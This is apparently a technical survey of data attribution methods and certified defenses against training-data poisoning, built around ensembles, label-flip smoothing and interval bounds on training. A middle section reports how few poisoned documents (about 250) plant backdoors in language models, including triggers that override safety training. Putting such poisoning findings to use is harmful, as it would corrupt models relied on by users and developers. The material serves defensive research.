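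These removal figures account for variation between random seeds, because a set counted only if networks trained without it got the photo wrong on average. Retraining confirmed this for more than 90% of the sample. The true minimum may be smaller, because the search did not try every possible set.

This method requires training so many networks that it is practical only for models that train very quickly, not for large language models. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one GPU. A machine with eight GPUs could train 40,000 a day, so 300,000 took about a week of machine time.

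### Differentiating through a training run

The most accurate recent methods need only a few training runs' worth of computation for each prediction. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives every training example an importance, which is 1 if the example counts fully and 0 if it is absent. It fixes the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice, so the final model depends only on the importances. It calculates how a slight change in each importance would affect one output of the finished model.

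The calculation uses a technique called REPLAY, from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025). It works backwards through the training run:

1. Compute how the output responds to small changes in the final weights.
2. Reload the last training step. Work out how the importance of each example in its batch affected the output through that step.
3. Work out how the output responds to changes in the weights just before that step, then repeat for the previous step, and so on back to the start.
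4. Add up the effects of each example over all the steps.

In the taxi model with the two correct fares, two training steps move the weight from 1 to 2 to 2.5. The 2 km ride contributes 0.8 to the first step and 0.4 to the second. The second step halves the remaining distance to the correct weight, so it also halves any difference made by the first step. The estimated effect of the ride is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.8, and the predicted weight without it is 2.5 − 0.8 = 1.7. Training without the ride actually gives 1.38. As before, the error is large because the ride is half of the dataset. The ordinary influence formula would not apply here, because training stopped before it reached the minimum.

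Researchers test such methods with the linear datamodeling score. They remove a random 1% of the training examples, use the method to predict the resulting loss on a test input, then retrain and measure the real loss. They repeat this for many random sets and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and real losses. A score of 1 means the method ranked all the sets correctly, and a score near 0 means it did no better than guessing.

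| Method | Model | Score, 1% removed | Score, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best older method | image network, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | – |
| MAGIC (2025 test) | image network, CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | – |
| MAGIC (2025 test) | Gemma-2B, fine-tuned | 0.97 | – |
| MAGIC (2026 test) | image network, CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| MAGIC (2026 test) | small language model, fine-tuned | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| SPELL, a cheaper version | image network, CIFAR-10 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
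| SPELL, a cheaper version | small language model, fine-tuned | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The older methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, both approximate the influence formula. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used EK-FAC to study language models with up to 52 billion weights. On Gemma-2B, a Google language model with about two billion weights, neither method did better than guessing. The comparison put both methods at a disadvantage, because they predict how models behave on average over many seeds, while the test required predictions about one particular run.

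Explaining one prediction with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so explaining a thousand takes as much as several thousand training runs. MAGIC also works only if small changes in the importances have smooth effects, which is not true of many standard training routines. Developers can often modify the routine to fix this. They can also start the analysis from the model after a few hundred training steps, but then MAGIC cannot measure the effect of data used before that point.

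Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to share computation across many predictions. One backward pass can measure a weighted combination of several outputs as easily as a single output. Their method, SPELL, selects the combinations and reconstructs the separate effects from them. The SPELL scores in the table come from 100 backward passes for 500 predictions, a fifth of the number MAGIC needs, though SPELL also adds a forward calculation to each pass. SPELL was much less accurate than MAGIC, but it did better than the other computationally practical methods in the comparison.

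All the language model results in the table concern fine-tuning, in which a finished model learns from a small additional dataset. They do not show that anyone can trace the outputs of a leading language model back to the trillions of tokens in its original training data.

### When effects do not add up

The score also has a weakness, because it tests only random removals. Influence functions, datamodels and MAGIC all predict the effect of removing a group by adding up the effects of its members. Suppose a dataset contains two copies of a photo, and the model needs at least one of them to classify a test image correctly. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so each has an estimated effect of about zero. The predicted effect of removing both is therefore also about zero, but the model would then misclassify the image. A random 1% of the data rarely contains both copies, so a method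 can make this error and still get a high score.

In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) points out that removing closely related examples is one of the most important uses of these methods. For instance, an artist may want to know whether a model would have produced a certain image without any of the artist's work in its training data. Gunn's method also estimates how the effects of two, three or more examples combine. Storing every combination would take far too much space, so the method keeps only random summaries.

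Gunn proved that the error can be made as small as desired, but halving it takes roughly four times as much computation and storage. The proof assumes that the effects of larger combinations shrink quickly enough, a condition Gunn calls stability (different from uniform stability). Gunn has checked this condition only in a few experiments with microgpt, a tiny language model.

### How many poisoned documents change a language model

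In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch to test whether large datasets dilute poisoned examples, as developers once expected. Researchers had usually described attacks by the share of the data that was poisoned, and even 0.1% of a large model's training data is an enormous amount of text.

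Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a certain trigger. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. With three seeds for each combination, they trained 72 models in total. As a baseline, they had each model continue the same texts without the trigger.

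The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The amount of clean text made little difference. When Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned to ignore its safety training after a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 likewise hardly changed the effect of a given number of poisoned ones.

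Souly and colleagues studied only simple behaviours and did not test whether the backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

Later fine-tuning experiments also found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but the number needed varied, so the figure of 250 is not a general safety limit. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 examples for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. In the 161 training runs of *SilentCall* (2026), no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, and most became reliable only from about 1,000. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a model with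 7 billion weights needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion, though some of the results come from a single run.

Evidence is mixed on how well the effects of poisoned data survive further training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) found that backdoors from the first stage of training can survive clean later stages, and that they were more effective in larger models when the poisoned share stayed the same. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend with model size for a different effect, a general preference for one option over another. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the preference, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%.

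The poisoned share of the training data still affects how much a model's general quality suffers. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that performance on clean text worsens roughly as a power of the poisoned share. A backdoor needs only enough examples to teach one narrow response, whereas the effect of poor text depends on how much good text the model also trains on.

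Clean data can even strengthen an attack. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone had no visible effect, but training on them together with 100,000 clean examples produced a backdoor that worked 72% of the time. A team that tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

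### What a passed test shows

If a prediction changes whenever certain examples are left out of training, but not when only the random seed changes, the tester has shown that the prediction depends on those examples. If the prediction stays the same without them, the tester has shown only that none of the changes tried affected it.

The value of this test depends on how the tester chose the changes to the training data. If many random removals leave a prediction the same, that is useful evidence about accidental gaps in the data but weak evidence about an attacker, who does not choose at random. If a backdoor depends on 250 documents, removing a random 1% of the training data takes out only two or three of them on average, so the backdoor would almost certainly remain.

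A search guided by influence estimates or datamodels is a stronger test, because it tries the most damaging changes first. But it can miss combinations of changes whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and only a proof can cover every possible change.

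## Guarantees from ensembles and added noise

A developer free to choose the training procedure can pick one that makes it easy to prove that answers stay the same when the data changes. Some procedures train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their answers by vote. Others train on randomly altered labels and keep the most common answer. The proofs do not require a convex loss, so they can apply to deep networks.

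### Deep Partition Aggregation

The best-known voting method comes from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), or DPA for short:

1. Split the training set into k parts by a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values, divided the sum by k and used the remainder as the number of the part.
2. Train one model on each part. Fix the random seed and the order of the examples, so that the same part always produces the same model.
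3. For a new input, count the models' answers and return the most common one. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

The proof depends on the splitting rule. If the developer assigned examples to the parts in turn, an attacker who inserted one at the front would shift all the others to different parts and could change every model. Under the pixel rule, inserting or removing an example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote.

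Suppose 50 models classify a photo, and 31 answer "cat", 14 "dog" and 5 something else. The most damage one inserted or removed example can do is to turn a vote for "cat" into a vote for "dog", which reduces the lead of 17 by two. After eight such changes the vote is 23 to 22, and the answer is still "cat". A ninth could make it 22 to 23. In general, the answer survives any r insertions and removals if

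r ≤ (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2.

If the runner-up would win a tie, the lead is reduced by one vote. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the old example leaves one part and the new one may go into another. The photo's guarantee therefore covers eight inserted images or four replacements.

The developer does not need a clean dataset to use this guarantee. If an attacker has already inserted eight images and the models still vote 31 to 14, the clean dataset differs from the developer's by only eight removals, so models trained on it would also have answered "cat".

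### The loss of accuracy

Levine and Feizi measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote is guaranteed to classify correctly despite a given number of changes to the training set. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or removals at which this share is still half. GTSRB is a set of photos of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

| Dataset | Models | Training images per model | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the test images |
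|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

A vote among k models cannot certify more than k/2 changes, so a large guarantee requires many models, each trained on very little data. Handwritten digits are easy enough to classify that a vote among 3,000 weak models is still accurate. On CIFAR-10, a vote among just 50 models is only 70% accurate, whereas the networks that Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained on the whole dataset were about 92% accurate.

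If the attacker can change labels but not images, each model can learn from all the images and use only the labels in its own part. This variant certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 changed labels, and its overall accuracy was 89.0%.

In an extreme case, Levine and Feizi used one label per model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. A program first sorted the images into two clusters without using the labels, and each label then counted as a vote on which cluster held the 1s. The method was 95.5% accurate, and every correct answer would stay the same if up to 5,952 of the 13,007 labels were changed. The labels added very little information because the unlabelled images already separated the digits. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who alters the images, which might shift the clusters.

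### Getting more from the same votes

DPA's guarantee assumes that every change turns a vote for the winner into one for the runner-up. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, by Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), makes this worst case harder for the attacker to achieve by letting the parts overlap. The developer splits the data into k × d buckets and copies each bucket into d of k × d training sets. Each model still sees 1/k of the data on average, and each example still affects 1/k of the models.

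With k = 50 and d = 16, there are 800 models, and one inserted example affects 16 of them. Suppose 10 of these 16 vote for the winner, 2 for the runner-up and 4 for other classes. If all 16 then vote for the runner-up, the lead falls by 10 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 24 votes, or 3% of the total. In DPA with 50 models, one inserted example can reduce the lead by 2 of the 50 votes, or 4%.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses the votes that DPA wastes. The first round finds the two classes with the most votes. In the second, every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. If the five models that voted for neither "cat" nor "dog" all score "cat" higher than "dog", the second round ends 36 to 14, and an attacker needs at least 11 changes instead of 9 to overturn that result. The attacker could also keep "cat" out of the top two in the first round, or replace "dog"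 with a third class that does better against "cat". Rezaei and colleagues calculate a lower limit on the changes needed for each route and certify the smallest of these limits.

The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with k = 50.

| Method | Models trained | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
| Finite Aggregation | 1,600 | 61.3% | 50.3% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
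| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 1,600 | 62.6% | 52.6% | 38.8% | 22.0% |
| Run-off with 32 models per part | 1,600 | 66.0% | 61.5% | 56.1% | 47.6% |

Finite Aggregation gained at most 3.9 percentage points here and took 32 times as much training. A run-off needs no extra training, though it slightly lowers accuracy on clean data. With k = 250, training the models for DPA with a run-off took about 3 hours, compared with 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16.

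The last row follows an anonymous reviewer's suggestion to train 32 models on each part with different seeds and average their scores before the vote. Most of its gain comes from this averaging, since the run-off added at most 3.7 points on CIFAR-10. For the same amount of training, making each vote more reliable in this way helped much more than overlapping the parts.

### Training on randomly flipped labels

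*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) uses noise instead of separate parts. Suppose we flip each training label with probability q, train a classifier on the result and record its answer for one test input. The smoothed answer is the one that comes up most often over many repetitions, and p is the share of runs that give it.

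An attacker who changes a few labels before the random flips has little effect on this share, because the noise hides most of the difference. The proof for two classes measures how far r changed labels can shift the distribution of noisy datasets. The distance, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is r(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q). The majority answer cannot change while this distance is at most ½ ln(1/(4p(1 − p))). Solving for r gives

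r ≤ ln(1/(4p(1 − p))) / (2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)).

With q = 0.3 and p = 0.99, the right-hand side is 4.8, so the answer stays the same if up to four labels are changed. Raising q to 0.4 would increase the guarantee to 19 labels if p stayed the same. But noisier labels usually make the runs disagree more, and if p fell to 0.8, the guarantee would cover only two. Rosenfeld and colleagues give a slower calculation that certifies about twice as many changed labels.

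Training thousands of networks for each prediction would be impractical. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore use a fixed network to turn each input into a list of features, and train only a linear classifier on top by least squares. The classifier's output is a weighted sum of the training labels, as the taxi model's weight is (y₁ + 2y₂)/5. A program can calculate how random label flips affect such a sum without sampling flips or retraining the classifier, so the guarantee holds with certainty.

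On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training photos of dogs and fish, changing at most 23 labels could flip more than 99% of an undefended model's test predictions. The smoothed model classified 81.3% of the test photos correctly with a guarantee against the same number of changes. On CIFAR-10, it certified half the test images against 175 changed labels, and DPA's label variant later more than doubled that number.

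Other methods estimate the vote by sampling, for example by training on random subsets of the data. Each of their certificates has a small chance of being wrong, and these chances add up as a service makes more predictions. Differentially private training also uses noise to provide guarantees, but these limit the probability of a harmful result instead of ensuring a particular answer.

### Certificates against backdoors

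DPA guarantees that models trained on poisoned data give a particular input the same answer as models trained on clean data would. A backdoor attack alters the input as well as the training data, by adding a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee covers backdoor attacks if the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data.

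That condition can fail. In one attack on malware detectors, the trigger consists of features that detectors already treat as signs of harmless software. In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) tried to guarantee robustness against poisoned data and triggers together by adding noise to both, but found that existing smoothing methods had limited effectiveness.

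*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) combines DPA's vote with a proof about triggers. It trains one network on each part of the data. For a new input, an existing verification method then tries to prove that no trigger up to a given size could change each network's answer. If it cannot, that network abstains. Let N₁ be the number of proven votes for the winner, N₂ the proven votes for the runner-up and N₃ the abstentions. The answer survives

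r ≤ (N₁ − N₂ − N₃) / 2

insertions and removals, with the same adjustment for ties as in DPA. The formula subtracts the abstentions because a trigger might turn all of those networks without any poisoning. If 27 of the 31 votes for "cat" and 12 of the 14 for "dog" have proofs, and the other five votes do too, six networks abstain. The guarantee then falls from eight changes to four.

Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN on EMBER, a malware dataset with 600,000 training examples, after an attacker had altered 0.1% of them. Without a defence, 66.4% of the malware with a trigger passed as harmless. PECAN certified a wrong answer for 1.2% of this malware, but it certified the right answer for only 21.4% and gave no certificate for the remaining 77.4%. DPA alone certified wrong answers for 24.9%.

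A large share of files get no certificate partly because the required lead is so high. Altering 600 examples counts as 1,200 changes, so a certificate requires a lead of at least 2,400 votes among 3,000 networks after subtracting the abstentions. An operator would have to decide what to do with the uncertified files. When Zhang and colleagues accepted every majority answer without requiring a certificate, 74.5% of the answers were right, but 25.5% of the malware got through.

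PECAN also works only with simple networks so far. With a stronger verification method, certifying one small photo for 100 larger networks took 42 minutes.

### Attackers who adapt during training

All these guarantees cover a fixed number of changes. A model that keeps learning from its users may receive more poisoned examples every day, so the total would eventually exceed any fixed number. The attacker can also watch how the model responds and choose the next example accordingly.

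*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) limits the average harm over time instead. At each step, the attacker supplies the training example with probability ε, after seeing the current weights θ. Let ℓ(θ) be the harm that a model with these weights does, and θ′ the weights after the step. The defender may choose any function λ of the weights. Let c be the largest value of

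ℓ(θ) + (expected value of λ(θ′)) − λ(θ)

over all possible weights and all examples the attacker may supply. The long-run average harm then cannot exceed c. To see why, add up the expression over many steps. Each λ(θ′) cancels the λ(θ) of the next step, so only the first and last values remain, and dividing by the number of steps makes them negligible.

For example, a taxi company moves its price per kilometre 10% of the way towards the fare paid after every 1 km ride. Honest passengers pay $3. An attacker takes one ride in ten and may pay anything from $2 to $4.

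Let ℓ be the error in the price, and let λ be ten times that error. Each step shrinks the existing error by 10%, and the attacker adds at most 10 cents in one step out of ten, an average of at most 1 cent per step. The expected λ after a step is therefore at most 9 × error + $0.10. Adding ℓ and subtracting the old λ leaves c = $0.10. The average error therefore cannot exceed 10 cents per kilometre, whatever the attacker learns.

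Finding a good λ is much harder for complicated models. Bose and colleagues found one for estimates of averages and for linear classifiers. They tested the classifiers on pairs of image classes with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, and none of the attacks they tried exceeded the calculated limit. They also applied the method to a simple reward model, which scores how helpful a chatbot's answers are, and used the limits to choose safer training settings. They leave deep learning to future work. Because the guarantee covers an average, it does not protect any particular answer.

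### Language models

DPA cannot be applied directly to language models because each token depends on the ones before it. A certificate for the tenth token no longer holds if the attacker can change the third. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) certifies a passage by taking the smallest guarantee among its tokens. The models have to vote on each token before any of them can generate the next.

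Many changes to a text are harmless, such as beginning an answer with "To" instead of "You". Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability, which means that no token changes, from validity, which means that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often easier to certify. Suppose 50 models vote 31, 14 and 5 for three tokens, and none votes for the harmful one. Changing nine votes might make the runner-up win. The attacker would need to change at least 16 votes, all from the leader, to make the harmful token win by 16 to 15.

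Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a billion-weight language model, each on 100 of 50,000 examples, to choose which software tool to call. For half of the test requests, an attacker would have to insert or remove at least 249 examples, about 0.5% of the data, to cause a different valid tool call. The copies' vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. On one GPU, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3.

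Guarantees for free text were much weaker. Using 20 copies trained on people's preferences between answers, Ghitu and Wicker could certify about the first six tokens against one change, and less than one token on average against nine changes. A run-off extended the guarantee against one change to about eight tokens. An attacker seeking a chosen unsafe answer could not force any of roughly the first 20 to 25 tokens with one change, or any of the first eight or nine with nine changes.

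### Computing costs

Training many models need not take much more compute than training one, because each sees only a small share of the data. Levine and Feizi trained 50 CIFAR-10 models in about 75 minutes total on one GPU, and Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a model in less than two hours.

The larger computational burden comes after training, because every prediction requires all the models. Ghitu and Wicker reply that running the copies in parallel would bring the delay back to 0.3 seconds, but a popular service would still do 500 times as much computation per answer. Fine-tuning only the last three layers lets the copies share the rest of their computation, which made answers about six times faster. It also reduced accuracy to 54% and the typical guarantee from 249 changes to 163.

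### Small certified budgets

Nine changes out of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images is 0.018% of the data, which an attacker could easily exceed. Zhang and colleagues reply that even small guarantees are useful alongside filters, because an attacker then has to plant more examples, which makes the poisoning easier to detect. This depends on how well the filters work, and the ones they tested on malware struggled to find the poisoned 0.1% of the data.

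*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task requires at least n clean examples to learn, no method can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. If this is true, the number DPA tolerates would be within a constant factor of the best possible, provided that its models learn from as few examples as possible. The results above are consistent with this, since the largest gains came from models that learned more from the same labels. But the conjecture has no general proof, and a constant factor could still be large in practice.

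Certified budgets may also understate real robustness, because DPA assumes that one change is always enough to flip a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses knowledge of the models' internals to get tighter guarantees against changed labels. Ghitu and Wicker also tested an attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than they could certify against. In the worst case, it succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against the vote.

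### Pretrained features

Many of the best results rely on a pretrained network. Rosenfeld and colleagues took their Dogfish features from a network trained on other ImageNet photos, and all 500 of Ghitu and Wicker's copies began as the same language model. If that model contained a backdoor, every copy could inherit it and they might all vote for the attacker's answer, which would give that answer the highest possible certified robustness.

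Rosenfeld and colleagues answer that their guarantee is valid for any features, good or bad. This is true as long as the features stay fixed, but the guarantee does not cover poisoned data that shaped the features. Levine and Feizi's label variant avoids the problem only by assuming that the images are trustworthy. Ghitu and Wicker state that their certificates for preference training cover only changes to the preference data.

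Extending DPA to the first stage of training would be very demanding. A developer would need at least 500 models to certify an answer against 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough for Souly and colleagues' backdoors. Each model would have to be trained from scratch on its own part of the text, and all would have to agree. If the training text of the largest model in that study were split 500 ways, each model of that size would get about 520 million tokens, or 0.04 per weight instead of 20.

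## Guarantees for a single model trained in the ordinary way

A developer who does not want to run hundreds of models can try to prove a guarantee about a single one. A program follows an ordinary training run and, at each step, keeps track of every result that a permitted change to the data could have produced. At the end, it checks whether a prediction is the same for all of them.

### Antidote and decision trees

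Researchers first did this for decision trees, simple models that classify an input through a series of yes-or-no tests. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2020) describes Antidote, a program that tries to prove that a tree would give the same answer if up to n training examples were missing. Such a proof covers an attacker who may have planted up to n examples, because removing the planted examples leaves the clean dataset.

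A small example in the paper has 13 numbers, each labelled white or black. The learning program splits them by whether the number is at most 10, because that split best separates the colours. Seven of the nine examples up to 10 are white, so the tree classifies the number 5 as white. Training a tree on each of the 92 possible datasets would show whether removing up to two examples could change this classification.

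Antidote handles all 92 at once. It stores the full dataset together with the number 2, meaning that up to two examples may be missing. Building a tree requires only counts, and Antidote calculates how far each count can fall. The question about 10 remains the best one whichever examples are missing. Among the examples with values up to 10, at least five out of at most nine are white, so the white share is at least 5/9. At most two out of at least seven are black, so the black share is at most 2/7. Every one of the 92 trees therefore answers "white".

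The true minimum for white is 5/7, because removing two white examples also reduces the total to seven. Antidote gets 5/9 by dividing the lowest white count by the highest total, although no single dataset has both. The result is still sound and is precise enough here. The fast methods for neural networks lose precision in the same way, but their losses add up over many training steps.

Using decision trees trained on 13,007 images of handwritten 1s and 7s, Antidote proved that 38 of 100 test predictions would stay the same despite 64 planted training examples. The trees were two questions deep, and successful proofs took about 800 seconds on average. Checking the same claim by retraining would require training about 10¹⁷⁴ trees. Deeper trees are harder to certify, partly because the best question may differ between possible training sets, and Antidote has to track every candidate.

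### From changed data to a set of weights

Training a neural network adjusts every weight many times, and one changed example can affect all the later steps. Researchers therefore describe the possible results of training instead of the possible datasets, T(D). The reachable parameter set contains every setting of the weights that training could produce from a dataset in T(D). Its exact shape is usually too complicated to compute, so a program finds a simpler set Θ that contains it. The simplest choice for Θ is an interval for each weight.

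A limit on the weights also gives a limit on the outputs. Let J again be a score that rises as the model gets worse. Since M(D′) lies in Θ for every dataset D′ in T(D),

(maximum of J(M(D′)) over all D′ in T(D)) ≤ (maximum of J(θ) over all θ in Θ).

Computing the left side directly would require training on every dataset. The right side concerns one network whose weights vary within known limits, and methods already exist for bounding its outputs. If the right side is below the threshold in P, P holds for every dataset. If it is above the threshold, the proof fails, but the weights that caused the failure may be impossible to produce from any dataset.

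### Abstract Gradient Training

The most general method of this kind is Abstract Gradient Training, or AGT, by Sosnin and colleagues. Its fastest version uses intervals and works as follows:

1. Begin with the known starting weights, so that every interval has zero width.
2. For each example in the batch, calculate the lowest and highest gradient it could have with any weights in the current intervals. If the attacker may alter examples, do this again with the alterations allowed.
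3. Use these limits to find the lowest and highest possible average gradient when at most n examples have changed.
4. Update the intervals. The new lower limit of a weight is the old lower limit minus the learning rate times the highest average gradient. The new upper limit is the old upper limit minus the learning rate times the lowest average gradient.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every batch.
6. Run each test input through the network with the final intervals. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no permitted change to the data can alter the prediction.

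The calculation in step 3 depends on the perturbation model. If n examples may be removed, the program finds the upper bound on the average gradient by leaving out the n examples with the smallest gradients. If labels or inputs may change, it adds the n largest increases that such changes could cause.

The effect of replacing examples is harder to bound, because a new example could have a gradient of any size. The developer therefore has to clip each example's gradient to between −κ and κ during training, so that n new examples can shift the sum by at most nκ. The guarantee holds only for models trained with this clipping, which is a small departure from ordinary training.

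AGT's guarantees hold only for fixed starting weights, data order and training settings. The attacker may know all of these but can change only the data. AGT allows for n changes in every batch because it does not track which changes the attacker has already used, so a certificate for n changes in the whole dataset is sound but conservative. Sosnin and colleagues report that the interval version typically increases training time by less than a factor of two.

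### How looseness builds up

Two steps of the taxi model are enough to show the main weakness of intervals. Suppose the dataset has only a 1 km ride for $1 and a 2 km ride for $2. The weight θ starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and every step uses both rides. One of the two fares may be wrong by up to $1.

At θ = 0, the gradients are −2 and −8, which average −5 and move θ to 0.5. A $1 error changes the gradient by 2 for the short ride and by 4 for the long one, so the long ride is the worst case. The average gradient can be anywhere from −7 to −3, so θ ends up between 0.3 and 0.7. This range is exact because long-ride fares of $1 and $3 produce its endpoints.

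At the second step, the gradient depends on where θ is in that range. It lies between −1.4 and −0.6 for the short ride, and between −5.6 and −2.4 for the long one. Their sum is between −7 and −3. A possible fare error widens this to between −11 and 1, so the average is between −5.5 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives

lowest θ = 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25

highest θ = 0.7 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 1.25.

The true range is 0.45 to 1.05, so the quote for a 10 km ride can vary from $4.50 to $10.50, but the intervals allow anything from $2.50 to $12.50. If P requires the quote to stay below $11, P is true, but this method cannot certify it.

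The error comes from using two values of θ at once. The average gradient is −5.5 only if θ is 0.3, but the calculation for the upper limit subtracts it from 0.7. In real training, a higher weight has a higher gradient, which pulls it back. With fares y₁ and y₂, the actual update is

new θ = 0.5 × (old θ) + 0.1y₁ + 0.2y₂,

so each step halves any earlier difference. In the interval calculation, each step multiplies the earlier width by 1.5 instead. After t steps, the interval is 0.8 × (1.5ᵗ − 1) wide, while the true range is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5ᵗ) wide. After ten steps the widths are about 45 and 0.8, and the interval no longer provides any useful information about the fare.

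### Experiments with Abstract Gradient Training

Since looseness grows with each step, AGT gives its best results when training is short. Large batches also help, because n altered examples then have less effect on the average gradient. The main experiments on poisoning used both:

| Dataset | Examples in dataset | What AGT covered | Batch size | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | 2,049,280 | small networks, typically with 50 hidden neurons | 100 to 10,000 | 1 |
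| MNIST digits | 60,000 | linear model with 32 features | 60,000 | 3 |
| Retinal scans | 97,477 | last layer of a small image network | 6,000 | 2 |
| Driving videos | 31,573 | final layers of a steering network | 10,000 | 2 |

On the electricity data, the limits on the model's error were still informative when all 10,000 examples in a batch could be slightly wrong. The guarantees were weaker for wider and deeper networks and for networks trained at a higher learning rate.

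For the retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues first trained a network to tell normal from abnormal scans, leaving out drusen, the rarest abnormality. They then fine-tuned its last layer on batches in which half the scans showed drusen, and assumed that an attacker had tampered with the drusen scans. Certified accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before fine-tuning only when at least 600 of the drusen scans in each batch, or a fifth, had wrong labels. It fell as far when the attacker instead altered about 500 of the images by slightly more than 0.02 per pixel.

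Backdoors were harder to rule out because the attacker can also alter the test image. Even with clean training data, allowing a trigger to change each pixel by 0.009 reduced certified accuracy to below 50%.

The steering network had learned from five videos, and fine-tuning on a sixth taught it to handle difficult lighting. The guaranteed limit on its steering error rose with the number of wrong labels and was very sensitive to how wrong each label could be.

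In the MNIST experiment, AGT computed its guarantees against changed labels in a few seconds, whereas training the 3,000 models in the Deep Partition Aggregation ensemble took about 20 hours. But the ensemble gave stronger guarantees in every test. AGT did better than Rosenfeld and colleagues' method of random label flips only when few labels could change. AGT also required simplifying the task by reducing each image to 32 features, because its limits are particularly loose for models that choose among several classes.

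A developer can therefore certify a single model with little compute and run it with the usual amount, but gets a weaker guarantee. Sosnin and colleagues suggest that future work could combine the two approaches. For instance, a developer might use AGT to prove that some members of an ensemble would vote the same way even if the attacker changed data in the part they were trained on.

### FullCert and MIBP-Cert

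Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) also follow training with intervals in *FullCert*, but they assume an attacker who may slightly alter every training example and the test input. Training from scratch on Two-Moons, an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking half-circles, they certified 75% of the test points against changes of up to 0.001. On handwritten 1s and 7s, they certified 60% against changes of up to 0.0001. Guessing would be right about half the time on either task.

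Their analysis of convex losses explains what happened to the taxi model. Subtracting one interval from another always adds their widths, so the intervals for the weights can never shrink. Training can also start to diverge once these intervals overlap the range of best possible weights. The taxi model's interval overlaps that range after one step, because it reaches 0.7, and 0.6 is the best weight if the long ride cost $1. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that training should use few, small steps. They got higher certified accuracy when they trained on clean data first, which left less to learn from suspect data.

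Their next method, *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024), avoids the double use of θ. It represents each training step as a set of equations that cover the forward pass, the loss, the gradients and the update. In these equations, the weight that determines the gradient is the same weight that the update changes. A solver finds the lowest and highest value each weight can have after the step. For the taxi model, this gives the true range after the second step, 0.45 to 1.05.

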